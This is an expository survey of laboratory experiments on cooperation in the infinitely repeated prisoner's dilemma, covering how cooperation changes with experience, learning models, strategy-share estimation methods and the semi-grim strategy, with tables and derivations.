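Ten matches may not be enough for behaviour to settle. In *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Dal Bó and Fréchette (2011) had 266 students at New York University play 23 to 77 matches each, with a randomly chosen partner every time. Each student played only one of six games, which combined two continuation probabilities with three payoff levels for mutual cooperation. The table shows how many subjects cooperated in round 1 and the belief threshold p*.

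| δ | g | ℓ | Belief threshold p* | Cooperation in the first match | Average over all matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.57 | 1.86 | Cooperation never pays | 34% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.87 | 0.72 | 54% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.57 | 0.38 | 57% | 39% |
| 0.75 | 2.57 | 1.86 | 0.81 | 34% | 26% |
| 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.87 | 0.27 | 37% | 61% |
| 0.75 | 0.09 | 0.57 | 0.16 | 57% | 85% |

In the first match, subjects hardly responded to the continuation probability (δ), and with the middle payoffs, fewer cooperated at δ = 0.75 than at δ = 0.5. Over the whole session, however, cooperation was higher at δ = 0.75 for every set of payoffs.

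In five of the six games, cooperation changed as expected, rising when the initial share of cooperators was above the belief threshold and falling when it was below. The exception was the game with δ = 0.5 and a threshold of 0.38, where cooperation declined even though 57 per cent cooperated at first. The small stakes may be part of the reason. At the starting rate of cooperation, a subject who played grim trigger could expect to earn about 4 cents more per match than one who always defected. In the game with the same payoffs and δ = 0.75, the advantage was about 19 cents. A subject could easily miss a difference of 4 cents in matches that lasted two rounds on average.

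Dal Bó and Fréchette also compared matches that began in the first ten rounds of a session with matches that began after 110 rounds. In the game where cooperation can't be an equilibrium, first-round cooperation fell from 29 to 6 per cent. In the two games where it can be an equilibrium but isn't risk-dominant, first-round cooperation fell from 31 to about 14 per cent, then rose to 22 per cent. In the three games where cooperation is risk-dominant, it rose from 47 to 71 per cent.

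Even in those three games, cooperation was higher in the last match than in the first in only six of the nine sessions, and lower in the other three. Only the game with the lowest threshold reached high cooperation in all its sessions. Risk dominance therefore makes growing cooperation more likely but doesn't guarantee it.

### The pooled experiments

For their survey, Dal Bó and Fréchette combined 157,170 choices by 2,415 subjects in 32 treatments from 15 papers. Papers co-written by one or both of them supplied 73 per cent of the subjects, but the main results also hold in other researchers' data.

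The survey includes an estimate of what Roth and Murnighan would have found if their subjects had gained experience. Dal Bó and Fréchette measured how first-round cooperation depended on δ, g and ℓ in matches 1, 7 and 15 of the newer experiments, and then applied the results to the 1978 payoffs:

| First-round cooperation | δ = 0.105 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.895 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roth and Murnighan's subjects | 19% | 30% | 36% |
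| Predicted, match 1 | 49% | 55% | 62% |
| Predicted, match 7 | 30% | 49% | 69% |
| Predicted, match 15 | 20% | 50% | 81% |

The predicted cooperation rate in match 1 is higher than in the original 1978 experiment, but the effect of δ is similar. Raising δ from its lowest to its highest value increases the predicted rate by about 14 percentage points, compared with 17 in the experiment. By match 15, the predicted increase is 61 points. For these payoffs, cooperation becomes risk-dominant at exactly δ = 0.5, where the predicted rate barely changes with experience.

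The estimates for match 15 are based on 1,030 subjects, compared with 2,305 for match 7, because many sessions had ended by then. Part of the later change could therefore come from differences between the experiments that remained and those that dropped out. But this can't be the whole explanation, because cooperation was already rising at high δ and falling at δ = 0 while all the treatments were still in the sample.

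Splitting the games by risk dominance shows a similar pattern. In match 1, 54 per cent of subjects cooperated in round 1 when cooperation was risk-dominant and 36 per cent when it wasn't. By match 7 the rates were 56 and 16 per cent, and by match 15 they were 63 and 20 per cent. The gap widened mostly because subjects learned not to cooperate when cooperation wasn't risk-dominant. Even when it was, more than a third of subjects still defected in round 1 of match 15.

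These averages also cover very different games. Cooperation was risk-dominant in two of the treatments with δ = 0.875, but 86 per cent of subjects cooperated in the first round of match 7 when g and ℓ were both one third, compared with only about a third when g was 0.5 and ℓ was 3.5.

In the pooled data too, subjects cooperate less when the loss from cooperating with a defector, ℓ, is larger. With g and δ held constant, raising ℓ by 1 lowers first-round cooperation by about 6 percentage points in match 1, 8 in match 7 and 14 in match 15, although the last estimate is imprecise. The equilibrium condition doesn't depend on ℓ, so this is good evidence that subjects worry about meeting a defector and that the worry persists with experience.

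If uncertainty about the partner holds cooperation back, letting players talk first should change which games favour it. Maximilian Andres has proposed a separate threshold for games in which players can communicate before choosing their strategies. In laboratory tests of payoff changes for which this threshold and the usual ones gave different predictions, cooperation changed as the new threshold predicted.

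### What changes a player's mind between matches

Dal Bó and Fréchette then used almost 46,000 first-round choices from the pooled data to find out why a subject cooperates in one match and not in the next. If the previous partner had opened with cooperation, the subject was 12 percentage points more likely to do the same in the next match, which was usually with a different partner. You would expect this if people use each partner to estimate how common cooperators are in the group.

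The size of the effect depends on the game. In the 2011 experiment, it was only 7 percentage points in games where cooperation could not be an equilibrium. It was 34 percentage points in the game with the middle payoffs and δ = 0.75, where first-round cooperation averaged 61 per cent. Players in that game had more reason to pay attention to what others did, because groups could end up mostly cooperating or mostly defecting.

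People are also more likely to open with cooperation after a long match, by about 6 percentage points for every ten extra rounds. This is harder to explain as sensible learning, since subjects know the continuation probability δ and the length of one match carries no information about the next. Most of the subjects Dal Bó questioned knew how many rounds to expect, so Dal Bó and Fréchette suggest that the effect comes either from the minority who didn't or from people reassessing the value of cooperation after seeing it pay off.

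How experimenters end matches may contribute to this sensitivity. Fréchette and Yuksel (2016), in *Infinitely Repeated Games in the Laboratory*, compared the usual random ending with three alternatives. In one, subjects played in blocks of four rounds and found out only after each block whether the match had already ended. Any rounds after the end didn't count towards their pay. Everyone saw at least four rounds of a partner's behaviour, even when only the first one counted. Subjects cooperated most under the usual random ending, but their choices under it also depended more on what had happened in earlier matches.

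People can also change their behavior quickly when the payoffs change. After 12 matches, Fréchette and Yuksel lowered the payoff for mutual cooperation so far that cooperation could no longer be an equilibrium. According to the survey, cooperation fell rapidly. The subjects had evidently not been cooperating just out of habit.

A subject's very first choice helps predict their choices much later. In the pooled data, subjects who cooperated in round 1 of match 1 were 29 percentage points more likely to open with cooperation in later matches, after controlling for the game, the last partner's opening move and the length of the last match. Dal Bó and Fréchette interpret the first choice as a sign of what type of player someone is. But the first choice could also influence later ones by changing what the player experiences. Someone who opens with defection rarely finds out how well a match can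 go after mutual cooperation, so they may keep defecting.

### Models that predict cooperation

Dal Bó and Fréchette built a learning model of the 2011 experiment to test whether such reactions are enough to produce the changes in whole groups. Each simulated player holds a belief about how many partners play tit-for-tat and how many always defect, and updates it after seeing each partner's first move. The player then picks whichever of the two strategies has the higher expected payoff, with some random error. They fitted the model separately to each subject, except the 20 per cent who always made the same first move, whom they treated as never changing.

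In simulations of up to 1,000 matches, cooperation fell to levels typical of one-round games wherever it wasn't risk-dominant, and approached 100 per cent in the most favourable game. The exception was the game with δ = 0.5 and a threshold of 0.38, where cooperation stayed around 40 per cent, so a mixed group doesn't necessarily settle on one kind of behaviour.

This model was fitted to the same sessions it was then used to reproduce. In *Predicting Cooperation with Learning Models*, Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder (2024) took on the harder task of predicting cooperation in a session without using any of its subjects' choices. They added newer experiments to the repeated games in the survey data, which gave them 161 sessions, 2,612 subjects and 232,298 choices.

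In their model, all players follow the same learning rule, and what they learn affects only how they open a match. The inputs are the known features of the game and the player's own past earnings. Let Δ be the amount by which δ exceeds the level at which cooperation becomes risk-dominant. The probability of opening a match with cooperation is then

1 / (1 + exp(−(α + βΔ + E)))

E represents experience and starts at zero. After each match, E rises by the learning rate λ times the player's total payoff from that match if the player opened with cooperation, and falls by the same amount if the player opened with defection. An opening move that earned a lot therefore becomes more likely next time. The average estimates are α = −0.268, β = 1.291 and λ = 0.182.

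After round 1, simulated players use a fixed form of semi-grim. They cooperate with probability 0.995 after mutual cooperation, 0.355 after a mixed outcome and 0.012 after mutual defection. These three probabilities bring the number of estimated values to six.

Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder illustrate the effect of experience with a game in which g and ℓ are 2 and δ is 0.8, so that Δ is zero. A new player opens with cooperation 43 per cent of the time. If both players cooperate throughout a five-round first match, each earns 5, and the probability that each opens the next match with cooperation rises to 66 per cent. If one player instead defects against a cooperator in round 1 and both defect in the remaining four rounds, the first defector earns 3, and that player's probability falls to 31 per cent.

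The model's typical error in predicting a session's average cooperation was about 12 percentage points, compared with 23 for a prediction that ignored the differences between games. A simple regression on Δ had a typical error of 14 points. The best of several machine-learning methods did about as well as the model, but was less accurate on types of game it hadn't been trained on. Models in which players learn which fixed strategy to use had typical errors of 13 or 14 points. When Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder let learning affect later rounds too, the predictions didn't improve. Most of the change in cooperation over a session therefore seems to come from changes in how people open a match.

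The learning rule also explains the effect of match length. Two cooperating players earn more the longer the match lasts, while a player who exploits a cooperator gains immediately. Long matches therefore reward opening with cooperation more than opening with defection, even if players infer nothing about δ.

Risk dominance slightly overpredicts when cooperation will grow with experience. First-round cooperation fell during sessions when Δ was negative and rose when it was above 0.15. Between those values, it stayed at about 50 per cent because the two opening moves earned roughly the same. Sessions in this middle range also varied widely, with average cooperation ranging from 15 to 70 per cent even after excluding the top and bottom 5 per cent of sessions. An experimenter who runs only two or three sessions of such a game could easily mistake chance differences between groups for a treatment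 effect.

Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder's simulations suggest that more experience wouldn't remove these differences between groups. After 10,000 matches in groups of 14, the median cooperation rate in the game with δ = 0.5 and a threshold of 0.38 was 40 per cent, but 90 per cent of groups ranged from 0 to 79 per cent. Larger groups varied less, but the range was still 24 to 60 per cent with 1,000 players. It narrowed to 44 to 49 per cent when every match in these large groups lasted exactly the expected number of rounds, so much of their remaining variation came from chance differences in match length.

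The two learning models' predictions agree for this game but differ for the most favourable one. In that game, almost all of Dal Bó and Fréchette's simulated players end up cooperating, while Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder's reach a median cooperation rate of 80 per cent. No laboratory session is long enough to show which prediction is right.

Everyone in the newer model has the same learning rule, so the model can explain some persistent defection without assuming a special type of person. A player who defects early and earns well from it may keep defecting even in a game that favours cooperation. Allowing for two types of player barely improved the predictions of average cooperation. It helped more with predicting an individual's next move, so the simpler model's good performance doesn't mean that people are all alike.

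### One rate, many possible strategies

We can't infer which strategies people use from the cooperation rate alone. Suppose 60 per cent of a group play grim trigger and 40 per cent always defect. If the grim trigger players switched to tit-for-tat, and nobody made mistakes, every move in every match would stay the same.

The rate doesn't show how many persistent defectors there are either. The average would be the same if every subject played tit-for-tat in six randomly chosen matches out of ten and always defected in the other four. You have to follow individuals across several matches to tell fixed strategies from this kind of switching.

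Individual matches only partly show which strategies subjects were using. In Dal Bó's games with δ = 0.75, 36 per cent of individual records fitted grim trigger and 39 per cent fitted always defect. But a subject who defects in a one-round match fits always defect even if they would have cooperated in the next round, and a match without any defection fits grim trigger even if the subject would have kept cooperating after a defection.

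## Estimating strategy shares from observed choices

If both players cooperate in every round, each could be following always cooperate, tit-for-tat or grim trigger, and even a defection may not be enough to separate the last two. A player who follows either rule without error cooperates in round 1 and answers a round-1 defection by defecting in round 2, so the two rules can't produce different moves before round 3. They differ in round 3 only if the partner defected in round 1 and cooperated in round 2, in which case the tit-for-tat player cooperates and the grim trigger player defects. Only a quarter of matches reach a third round at δ = 0.5, and about 56 per cent do at δ = 0.75.

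Even when people are observed over many matches, their choices often fit more than one strategy equally well. Heller and Tubul (2023), in *Strategies in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, analysed almost 146,000 choices by 1,734 subjects from the repeated games in the survey data. For each subject, they tested the 32 pure strategies that depend on at most the previous round to find which correctly predicted the most choices. Two or more strategies tied for first place for 45 per cent of subjects. About a third of subjects never experienced at least one of the four possible results of a round, so their choices don't show how they would have responded to it.

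Dal Bó and Fréchette argue that regressing each move on the result of the previous round isn't enough. This rules out strategies that look further back, and it doesn't fully account for how the partner's last move may have been a response to something the subject did earlier.

People who try to infer strategies from play face the same ambiguity. *Observing the Strategies Subjects Identify from Choice Data* describes an experiment in which subjects built models to fit histories of the game. When several strategies fitted a history equally well, subjects tended to infer one that punishes defection.

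### From choices to shares

Dal Bó and Fréchette introduced the most widely used solution, the strategy frequency estimation method, in their 2011 article. The researcher lists candidate strategies, then works out which move each one prescribes in every round a subject played, given what had happened earlier in the match.

The method assumes that each subject follows one candidate in all matches but makes the opposite move by mistake with probability ε, which is below one half. Without this allowance for error, a single unexpected move would rule out a strategy completely. If a subject made n choices and F of them fit strategy s, the likelihood of those choices under s is

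Lₛ = (1 − ε)^F × ε^(n − F)

As Bland's *Application: Strategy Frequency Estimation*, an online textbook chapter, points out, only the number of fitting choices matters, not where in the matches they occurred. The researcher doesn't know which strategy the subject uses, so the subject's overall likelihood is an average over the candidates, weighted by their unknown shares φ in the population:

φ₁L₁ + φ₂L₂ + φ₃L₃ + …

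Multiplying these averages across all subjects gives the likelihood of the whole data set. A computer then searches for the shares and error rate that maximize this likelihood.

Suppose a subject cooperates, defects and cooperates again in a three-round match, while the partner defects in round 1 and cooperates in round 2. (The partner's move in round 3 comes too late to matter.) With an error rate of 0.1, four candidates compare as follows:

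| Strategy | Prescribed moves | Choices that fit | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | C D C | 3 | 0.9³ = 0.729 |
| Grim trigger | C D D | 2 | 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.081 |
| Always cooperate | C C C | 2 | 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.081 |
| Always defect | D D D | 1 | 0.9 × 0.1² = 0.009 |

If all four strategies are equally common, the probability that this subject plays tit-for-tat is 0.729/0.9, or 81 per cent. The probability is 9 per cent each for grim trigger and always cooperate, and 1 per cent for always defect. If both players had cooperated in all three rounds instead, the first three strategies would each have a likelihood of 0.729, so the researcher could rule out always defect with some confidence but could not tell the other three apart.

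To see how the shares come out, suppose ten subjects meet partners who defect and then cooperate. Six of them play C D C and four defect in every round. If the only candidates are tit-for-tat, with share φ, and always defect, the likelihood of the ten records is

(0.729φ + 0.009(1 − φ))⁶ × (0.009φ + 0.729(1 − φ))⁴

The likelihood is largest when φ is 0.6025. If the error rate ε is also estimated, its estimate is zero, because each record fits one of the two candidates perfectly, and φ becomes exactly 0.6. But if all ten subjects had cooperated with cooperating partners and the list had included grim trigger and always cooperate, every division of the ten among the three cooperative strategies would have had the same likelihood, so there would have been no single best estimate.

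Real data sets contain many matches per subject, which the method combines. In an example from Dal Bó and Fréchette, a subject cooperates in most matches, where the partner also cooperates, but responds to a defection in a few others as a grim trigger player would. The researcher can interpret all of this subject's matches as grim trigger, including those that look like unconditional cooperation.

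Some subjects are easy to classify. Bland's chapter lists how many choices each strategy fits for several participants in the 2011 game where cooperation can't be an equilibrium. One participant defected in all 25 choices, and tit-for-tat and grim trigger each fit only 17 of them. At the estimated error rate of 6 per cent, these choices are more than three billion times as likely under always defect as under either of the other two strategies.

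Another participant in the same game made 13 choices that fit always defect, 12 that fit always cooperate, 11 that fit tit-for-tat and 5 that fit grim trigger. No candidate strategy matched the choices better than a coin toss would. The standard method still counts this person almost entirely as a constant defector, because each additional fitting choice multiplies the likelihood by 0.94/0.06, or about 16, and always defect was already by far the most common strategy in that game. The method has no category for people who follow none of the candidates, so it has to assign them to the candidates anyway.

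The assumption that subjects keep the same strategy in every match is clearly wrong early in a session, when many are still learning, so researchers usually estimate shares from later matches. Dal Bó and Fréchette used only matches that began after a subject had played 110 rounds. In simulations, the method still recovers how often subjects use each strategy on average, even if they choose a new one at random before each match. The estimated shares therefore don't show whether individuals stick to one strategy.

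### Shares in games without noise

The survey collects strategy shares for 17 treatments in which the experimenters added no errors to subjects' moves and subjects saw exactly what their partner had done. Eleven sets of shares are estimated from observed choices, and six come from experiments in which subjects specified their strategies. Always defect, grim trigger and tit-for-tat together account for a majority in 15 of the 17 treatments and for at least 70 per cent in 11.

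The table lists the eleven estimates in order of the belief threshold p*, the lowest probability of meeting a reciprocator that makes cooperation worth trying. Strategy shares are percentages.

| δ | g | ℓ | p* | Always defect | Grim trigger | Tit-for-tat | Suspicious tit-for-tat | Always cooperate | Other strategies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.57 | 1.86 | Never pays | 91 | 0 | 7 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
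| 0.75 | 2.57 | 1.86 | 0.81 | 66 | 0 | 23 | 0 | 0 | 11 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.87 | 0.72 | 76 | 0 | 6 | 8 | 0 | 10 |
| 0.75 | 2 | 2 | 0.67 | 64 | 7 | 15 | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.57 | 0.38 | 49 | 0 | 24 | 4 | 1 | 22 |
| 0.75 | 1 | 1 | 0.33 | 30 | 21 | 40 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.875 | 2 | 2 | 0.29 | 18 | 43 | 27 | 5 | 0 | 7 |
| 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.87 | 0.27 | 11 | 4 | 21 | 8 | 0 | 56 |
| 0.75 | 0.09 | 0.57 | 0.16 | 0 | 2 | 55 | 0 | 2 | 41 |
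| 0.75 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.13 | 14 | 32 | 39 | 2 | 0 | 13 |
| 0.875 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.05 | 6 | 12 | 15 | 0 | 24 | 43 |

The share of constant defectors mostly rises with the threshold. It is at least 64 per cent in the four games where cooperation isn't risk-dominant, and below 20 per cent in all five games with a threshold under 0.3. Raising δ from 0.5 to 0.75 lowers the share from 91 to 66 per cent with the least favourable payoffs, and from 49 per cent to zero with the most favourable payoffs in the 2011 experiment. Relentless defection among experienced players therefore depends heavily on the game, and can't be just the habit of a fixed minority.

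The conditional strategies show no such order. Grim trigger's share is 43 per cent in the game with a threshold of 0.29 but 4 per cent in the game with a threshold of 0.27. Backhaus and Breitmoser call such fluctuations puzzling and suspect that they come from restrictions in the estimation method rather than from the players.

The three main strategies fall short of a majority in only two games, and people cooperated a lot in both. Their choices therefore provide little evidence of how they respond to a defection. In the game with δ = 0.875 and g = ℓ = 0.33, the list also contained 20 candidate strategies, several of which fit steady cooperation equally well.

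This is also the only game in the table where always cooperate has a substantial share, at 24 per cent. Dal Bó and Fréchette describe its prevalence as low in all treatments, which is hard to reconcile with that figure. In the other ten games its share never exceeds 2 per cent, so people who cooperate generally seem willing to punish. Everyone playing always cooperate can't be an equilibrium, because a player who always cooperates gives a partner no reason not to defect.

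Win-stay lose-shift often wins evolutionary simulations but is nearly absent among experimental subjects. Its estimated share was at most 2 per cent in all six games of the 2011 experiment. More direct evidence, which doesn't depend on a list of candidate strategies, comes from choices made after a round of mutual defection. Win-stay lose-shift prescribes cooperation there, but subjects cooperated in 5 per cent of the 50,305 such choices that Heller and Tubul counted. Excluding subjects who defected almost all the time raises the figure only to 7 per cent.

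The share of suspicious tit-for-tat ranges from zero to 14 per cent, with no clear relation to the threshold. In the least cooperative games, researchers can hardly observe it. At δ = 0.5, half of all matches reach a second round, and in the game where cooperation can't be an equilibrium, only about 6 per cent of experienced subjects opened with cooperation. Someone who defects in round 1 therefore gets a chance to reciprocate cooperation in round 2 in roughly 3 matches out of 100. Some of the 91 per cent classified as constant defectors might have reciprocated if a partner had cooperated.

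### How reliable are the estimates?

Fudenberg and colleagues tested the method on simulated data with known strategy shares, and their estimates were consistent with those shares. In *Strategy choice in the infinitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (2019), Dal Bó and Fréchette compared estimates with the strategies that the same subjects had selected, and the two broadly agreed. Both tests support the method when the important strategies are on the list.

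Leaving out a popular strategy can badly distort the results, as the three-round example shows. Without tit-for-tat on the list, the subject who cooperated, defected and cooperated again has a 47 per cent chance of being a grim player, a 47 per cent chance of being an unconditional cooperator and a 5 per cent chance of being a constant defector. The method assigns the missing strategy's share to the closest candidates, in this case grim, which never forgives, and unconditional cooperation, which never punishes.

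The 2011 data provide a real example. Dal Bó and Fréchette originally used six candidates: always defect, always cooperate, grim trigger, tit-for-tat, win-stay lose-shift and a strategy that punishes each defection for exactly two rounds. Fudenberg and colleagues later re-estimated the shares with eleven candidates. For the game with δ = 0.75 and a threshold of 0.27, the results were:

| Strategy | Share with six candidates | Share with eleven candidates |
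|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 11% | 11% |
| Always cooperate | 30% | 0% |
| Grim trigger | 27% | 4% |
| Tit-for-tat | 33% | 21% |
| Suspicious tit-for-tat | Not on the list | 8% |
| All other candidates | 0% | 56% |

For the same choices, the estimated share of unconditional cooperators fell from nearly a third with the shorter list of strategies to zero with the longer one. The share of constant defectors changed by no more than about 4 percentage points in any of the six games. It makes sense that this share is much more stable, since always defect is the only common strategy that a player can reveal without the partner's help.

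Even with a short list of strategies, tit-for-tat is hard to separate from grim trigger. In the same game, Dal Bó and Fréchette estimated shares of 27 per cent for grim trigger (standard error 20 points) and 33 per cent for tit-for-tat (standard error 19). The standard error for always defect was half as large. In all six games, they failed to reject at the 5 per cent level the hypothesis that everyone used either always defect or tit-for-tat, and they built their learning model on these two strategies. With standard errors this large, though, the test would probably have missed a fair number of grim players. The combined share of tit-for-tat and grim trigger is more reliable than either share alone.

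The original method also assumes that everyone makes mistakes at the same rate. *Heterogeneous trembles and model selection in the strategy frequency estimation method* (Bland, 2020) lets this rate vary between subjects. In his textbook chapter, Bland re-estimated the six games from 2011 both ways, and every strategy's share changed by less than 4 percentage points.

Bland's estimates come from a Bayesian version of the method, which combines the data with a starting assumption about the shares. The assumption works like adding one imaginary subject to each of the six strategies, so in a game with 44 real subjects, a strategy that nobody uses still gets a share of 1/50. This is why several strategies that had a share of zero in 2011 now have 2 per cent.

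Researchers still use short lists for practical reasons. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026), which reports an experiment in which some people played the repeated game with an AI partner, uses the same six candidate strategies as the 2011 article, on the grounds that the histories were relatively short and a longer list would risk overfitting. When subjects could communicate with the AI only before play, an estimated 56 per cent followed grim trigger. When they could communicate repeatedly, the estimated share of grim trigger was 43 percentage points lower, and that of always cooperate reached 40 per cent.

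Repeated communication may have made people more willing to tolerate defection. But if it also made defection rarer, subjects had fewer chances to show whether they would punish it, which made the two strategies harder to tell apart. The estimated shift could then be larger than the real one.

### Grouping players without a fixed list

Heller and Tubul grouped their 1,734 subjects by behavior, without choosing the strategies in advance. They described each subject by five cooperation rates, one for round 1 and one for each of the four possible results of the previous round. They then used k-means clustering, an algorithm that sorts people into a chosen number of groups so that the members of each group are as close as possible to the group's average.

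With five groups, each group's average resembled a familiar strategy. All figures in the table are percentages, and the last five columns show how often each group's members cooperated.

| Closest strategy | Share of subjects | Round 1 | After mutual cooperation | After only the partner defected | After only the subject defected | After mutual defection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 29 | 7 | 18 | 16 | 9 | 2 |
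| Tit-for-tat | 25 | 85 | 98 | 29 | 75 | 6 |
| Grim trigger | 21 | 74 | 96 | 26 | 16 | 7 |
| Suspicious tit-for-tat | 20 | 22 | 95 | 39 | 52 | 7 |
| Always cooperate | 5 | 80 | 94 | 61 | 56 | 61 |

When Heller and Tubul instead assigned everyone to the best-fitting of the five pure strategies, they got nearly the same shares: 29, 26, 22, 20 and 3 per cent. The agreement supports the survey's list, because the clustering algorithm did not use information about which strategies theorists consider important.

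The groups also differ systematically from the pure strategies. Subjects in the tit-for-tat group did not retaliate against 29 per cent of unprovoked defections, and a quarter of the time they kept defecting against a partner who had just cooperated. The suspicious tit-for-tat group hardly reciprocated after a mixed result, cooperating 52 per cent of the time when the partner had cooperated and 39 per cent when the partner had defected. Under the pure strategy these figures would be 100 and zero.

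Heller and Tubul measured how much these differences matter on a scale where coin-toss predictions score zero. The best possible predictions from the last round alone, using each subject's own cooperation rates, score 100 per cent. The five pure strategies, each with its own error rate, scored 77.8 per cent, and the five groups scored 85.3 per cent. If people departed from pure strategies only through random mistakes, allowing a different cooperation rate after each result would have improved the score much less.

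The group shares vary with the game in much the same way as the earlier estimates. When the belief threshold is close to zero, about 85 per cent of subjects belong to the tit-for-tat, grim trigger and always cooperate groups. When it is close to one, about 90 per cent belong to the always defect and suspicious tit-for-tat groups. Subjects also tended to use strategies that earned well. The most cooperative groups earned well at low thresholds and the least cooperative at high ones, while the grim trigger group earned relatively high payoffs at all thresholds.

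Clustering requires no list of strategies, but researchers must make other choices, such as the number of groups. Four, five or six groups were all defensible by Heller and Tubul's criteria. A sixth group contained 13 per cent of subjects, who usually defected in the first round and seldom cooperated except after mutual cooperation. The always defect group was much more stable, containing 26 to 30 per cent of subjects as the number of groups varied from two to seven.

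If a subject never experienced a particular result, Heller and Tubul filled the gap with that person's overall cooperation rate. A tit-for-tat player who had met only cooperators would therefore get 100 per cent in every column and look like an unconditional cooperator.

The analysis also included early matches, in which people were still learning. Someone who switched from cooperation to defection halfway through a session could have averages that describe neither half. When Heller and Tubul removed up to half of the matches, starting with the earliest, the shares of the always defect and always cooperate groups rose by 3 to 5 percentage points. The suspicious tit-for-tat and grim trigger groups shrank by 3 to 6 points, evidently because some of their members had changed strategy during the session.

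Backhaus and Breitmoser illustrate a more basic objection with coins. They simulated 100 people who each tossed a fair coin four times, then clustered them by how often they had tossed heads. In every run they found at least three groups, with roughly 15, 50 and 85 per cent heads, although all the coins were identical. The algorithm treats each person's rate as exact, even though it is based on only four tosses.

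The strategy data have the same weakness after rounds in which only the subject defected, which is where tit-for-tat and grim trigger differ. Members of the tit-for-tat group faced this situation 1,814 times, or only about four times per person, and members of the grim trigger group faced it about six times each. If everyone had cooperated at random half the time, nearly a third of the people with four such choices would have cooperated at least three times and looked like reciprocators, and just as many would have cooperated at most once and looked like grim players.

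Clustering can't establish that tit-for-tat and grim players are separate groups. Backhaus and Breitmoser also find a group of constant defectors, but they argue that everyone else plays semi-grim, differing only in how often they cooperate in the first round.

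## Fixed rules or chance: how people respond to the last round

A semi-grim player leaves some moves to chance, so the same history can lead to cooperation in one match and defection in the next. A player who follows tit-for-tat or grim trigger would have to make a mistake to vary like this. To compare the two explanations, researchers measure how often people cooperate after each of the four possible results of the last round. Apart from its opening move, any rule that looks back only one round then comes down to four probabilities of cooperating:

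| Rule | After mutual cooperation | After only the partner defected | After only the player defected | After mutual defection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tit-for-tat | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Generous tit-for-tat | 1 | q | 1 | q |
| Grim trigger | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Win-stay lose-shift | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Semi-grim (approximate) | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Average of experienced subjects | 0.97 | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.04 |

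The last row comes from Backhaus and Breitmoser, who pooled the second halves of sessions from 12 experiments. It is closer to semi-grim than to any other rule in the table. But the average would also be about 0.33 if a third of people always cooperated after a mixed result and the rest never did. Researchers disagree about whether individuals behave like the average.

Four probabilities can't represent a rule such as tit-for-two-tats, which depends on the last two rounds. In games without noise, this limitation seems to matter little. Breitmoser tested how the last two rounds affected people's choices in 17 treatments. Each possible result of the last round had a significant effect in at least 15 treatments, while no result of the round before it had a significant effect in more than five.

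### Pavlov or generous tit-for-tat?

In evolutionary simulations, win-stay lose-shift, which biologists usually call Pavlov, does best when both players move at the same time, and generous tit-for-tat does best when they take turns. The first well-known experiment of this kind, Wedekind and Milinski's *Human Cooperation in the Simultaneous and the Alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* (1996), tested this prediction by having people play both versions. According to the website Frozen Evolution, the subjects were 58 first-year biology students at the University of Bern, who played for money and didn't know the theory.

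Wedekind and Milinski classed about 70 per cent of the students as Pavlov-like and 30 per cent as similar to generous tit-for-tat. Students mostly kept the same type of strategy in both the simultaneous and alternating games. As predicted, the Pavlov-like players seemed to do better in the simultaneous game and the others in the alternating one.

As the table above shows, Pavlov differs from grim trigger only in its response to mutual defection. Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber objected that the students rarely cooperated after mutual defection, which makes them look more like grim players. The objection is serious because players who don't cooperate then share only Pavlov's less friendly trait, its readiness to keep exploiting a cooperator.

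In a second experiment, *Working memory constrains human cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1998), Milinski and Wedekind interrupted some subjects after each round with the card game Memory. Most uninterrupted subjects were again Pavlov-like, but the interruptions raised the share who resembled generous tit-for-tat. One explanation is that players need to remember only the partner's last move for generous tit-for-tat, but both moves or the resulting payoff for Pavlov. The classification problem remains, however, because a distracted grim player who sometimes forgot an earlier defection and cooperated again would also look more like generous tit-for-tat.

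Later work suggests that using a strategy depends more on updating working memory than on holding information in it. In *The importance of working memory updating in the Prisoner's dilemma* (2015), tasks that forced people to keep replacing the contents of their working memory impaired their use of strategies, while tasks that only required them to hold on to information did not. Remembering one move is easy, but a player has to replace it with a new one every round.

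### Breitmoser's case for semi-grim

Breitmoser's 2015 article in the *American Economic Review* set aside the question of whether people play Pavlov or tit-for-tat. He used about 37,000 choices by 748 subjects, from the second halves of four experiments with 18 treatments. Average cooperation rates stayed close to 0.9 after mutual cooperation, 0.3 after either outcome in which only one player cooperated, and 0.1 after mutual defection, although payoffs and continuation probabilities differed widely. He also found an early precedent in a 1966 study by Anatol Rapoport and Abbe Mowshowitz, which reported rates of 0.81, 0.43, 0.37 and 0.22.

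The article is titled *Cooperation, but no reciprocity* because the rates in the middle are nearly equal, whereas tit-for-tat would give 0 and 1.

Breitmoser also showed that semi-grim can be an equilibrium. In the simplest case, the partner always cooperates after mutual cooperation, never after mutual defection, and with probability m after a mixed result. Mutual cooperation from now on is worth 1/(1 − δ), and permanent mutual defection is worth 0.

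If the partner is about to defect, cooperating costs ℓ now but raises the chance that the partner cooperates next round from 0 to m. If the partner is about to cooperate, defecting gains g now but lowers that chance from 1 to m. The player is indifferent in both situations if

ℓ = δm/(1 − δ)  and  g = δ(1 − m)/(1 − δ)

Adding the two equations gives g + ℓ = δ/(1 − δ), and therefore

δ = (g + ℓ)/(1 + g + ℓ)  and  m = ℓ/(g + ℓ)

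This value of δ is the threshold at which cooperation becomes risk-dominant. With the standard payoffs, the threshold is 0.6 and m is one third, close to the rate people show. At this threshold, a player is indifferent whatever the partner does next and so doesn't need to guess the partner's move, which is why theorists call the equilibrium belief-free. Other semi-grim equilibria of this kind exist at higher values of δ, but none exist below the threshold.

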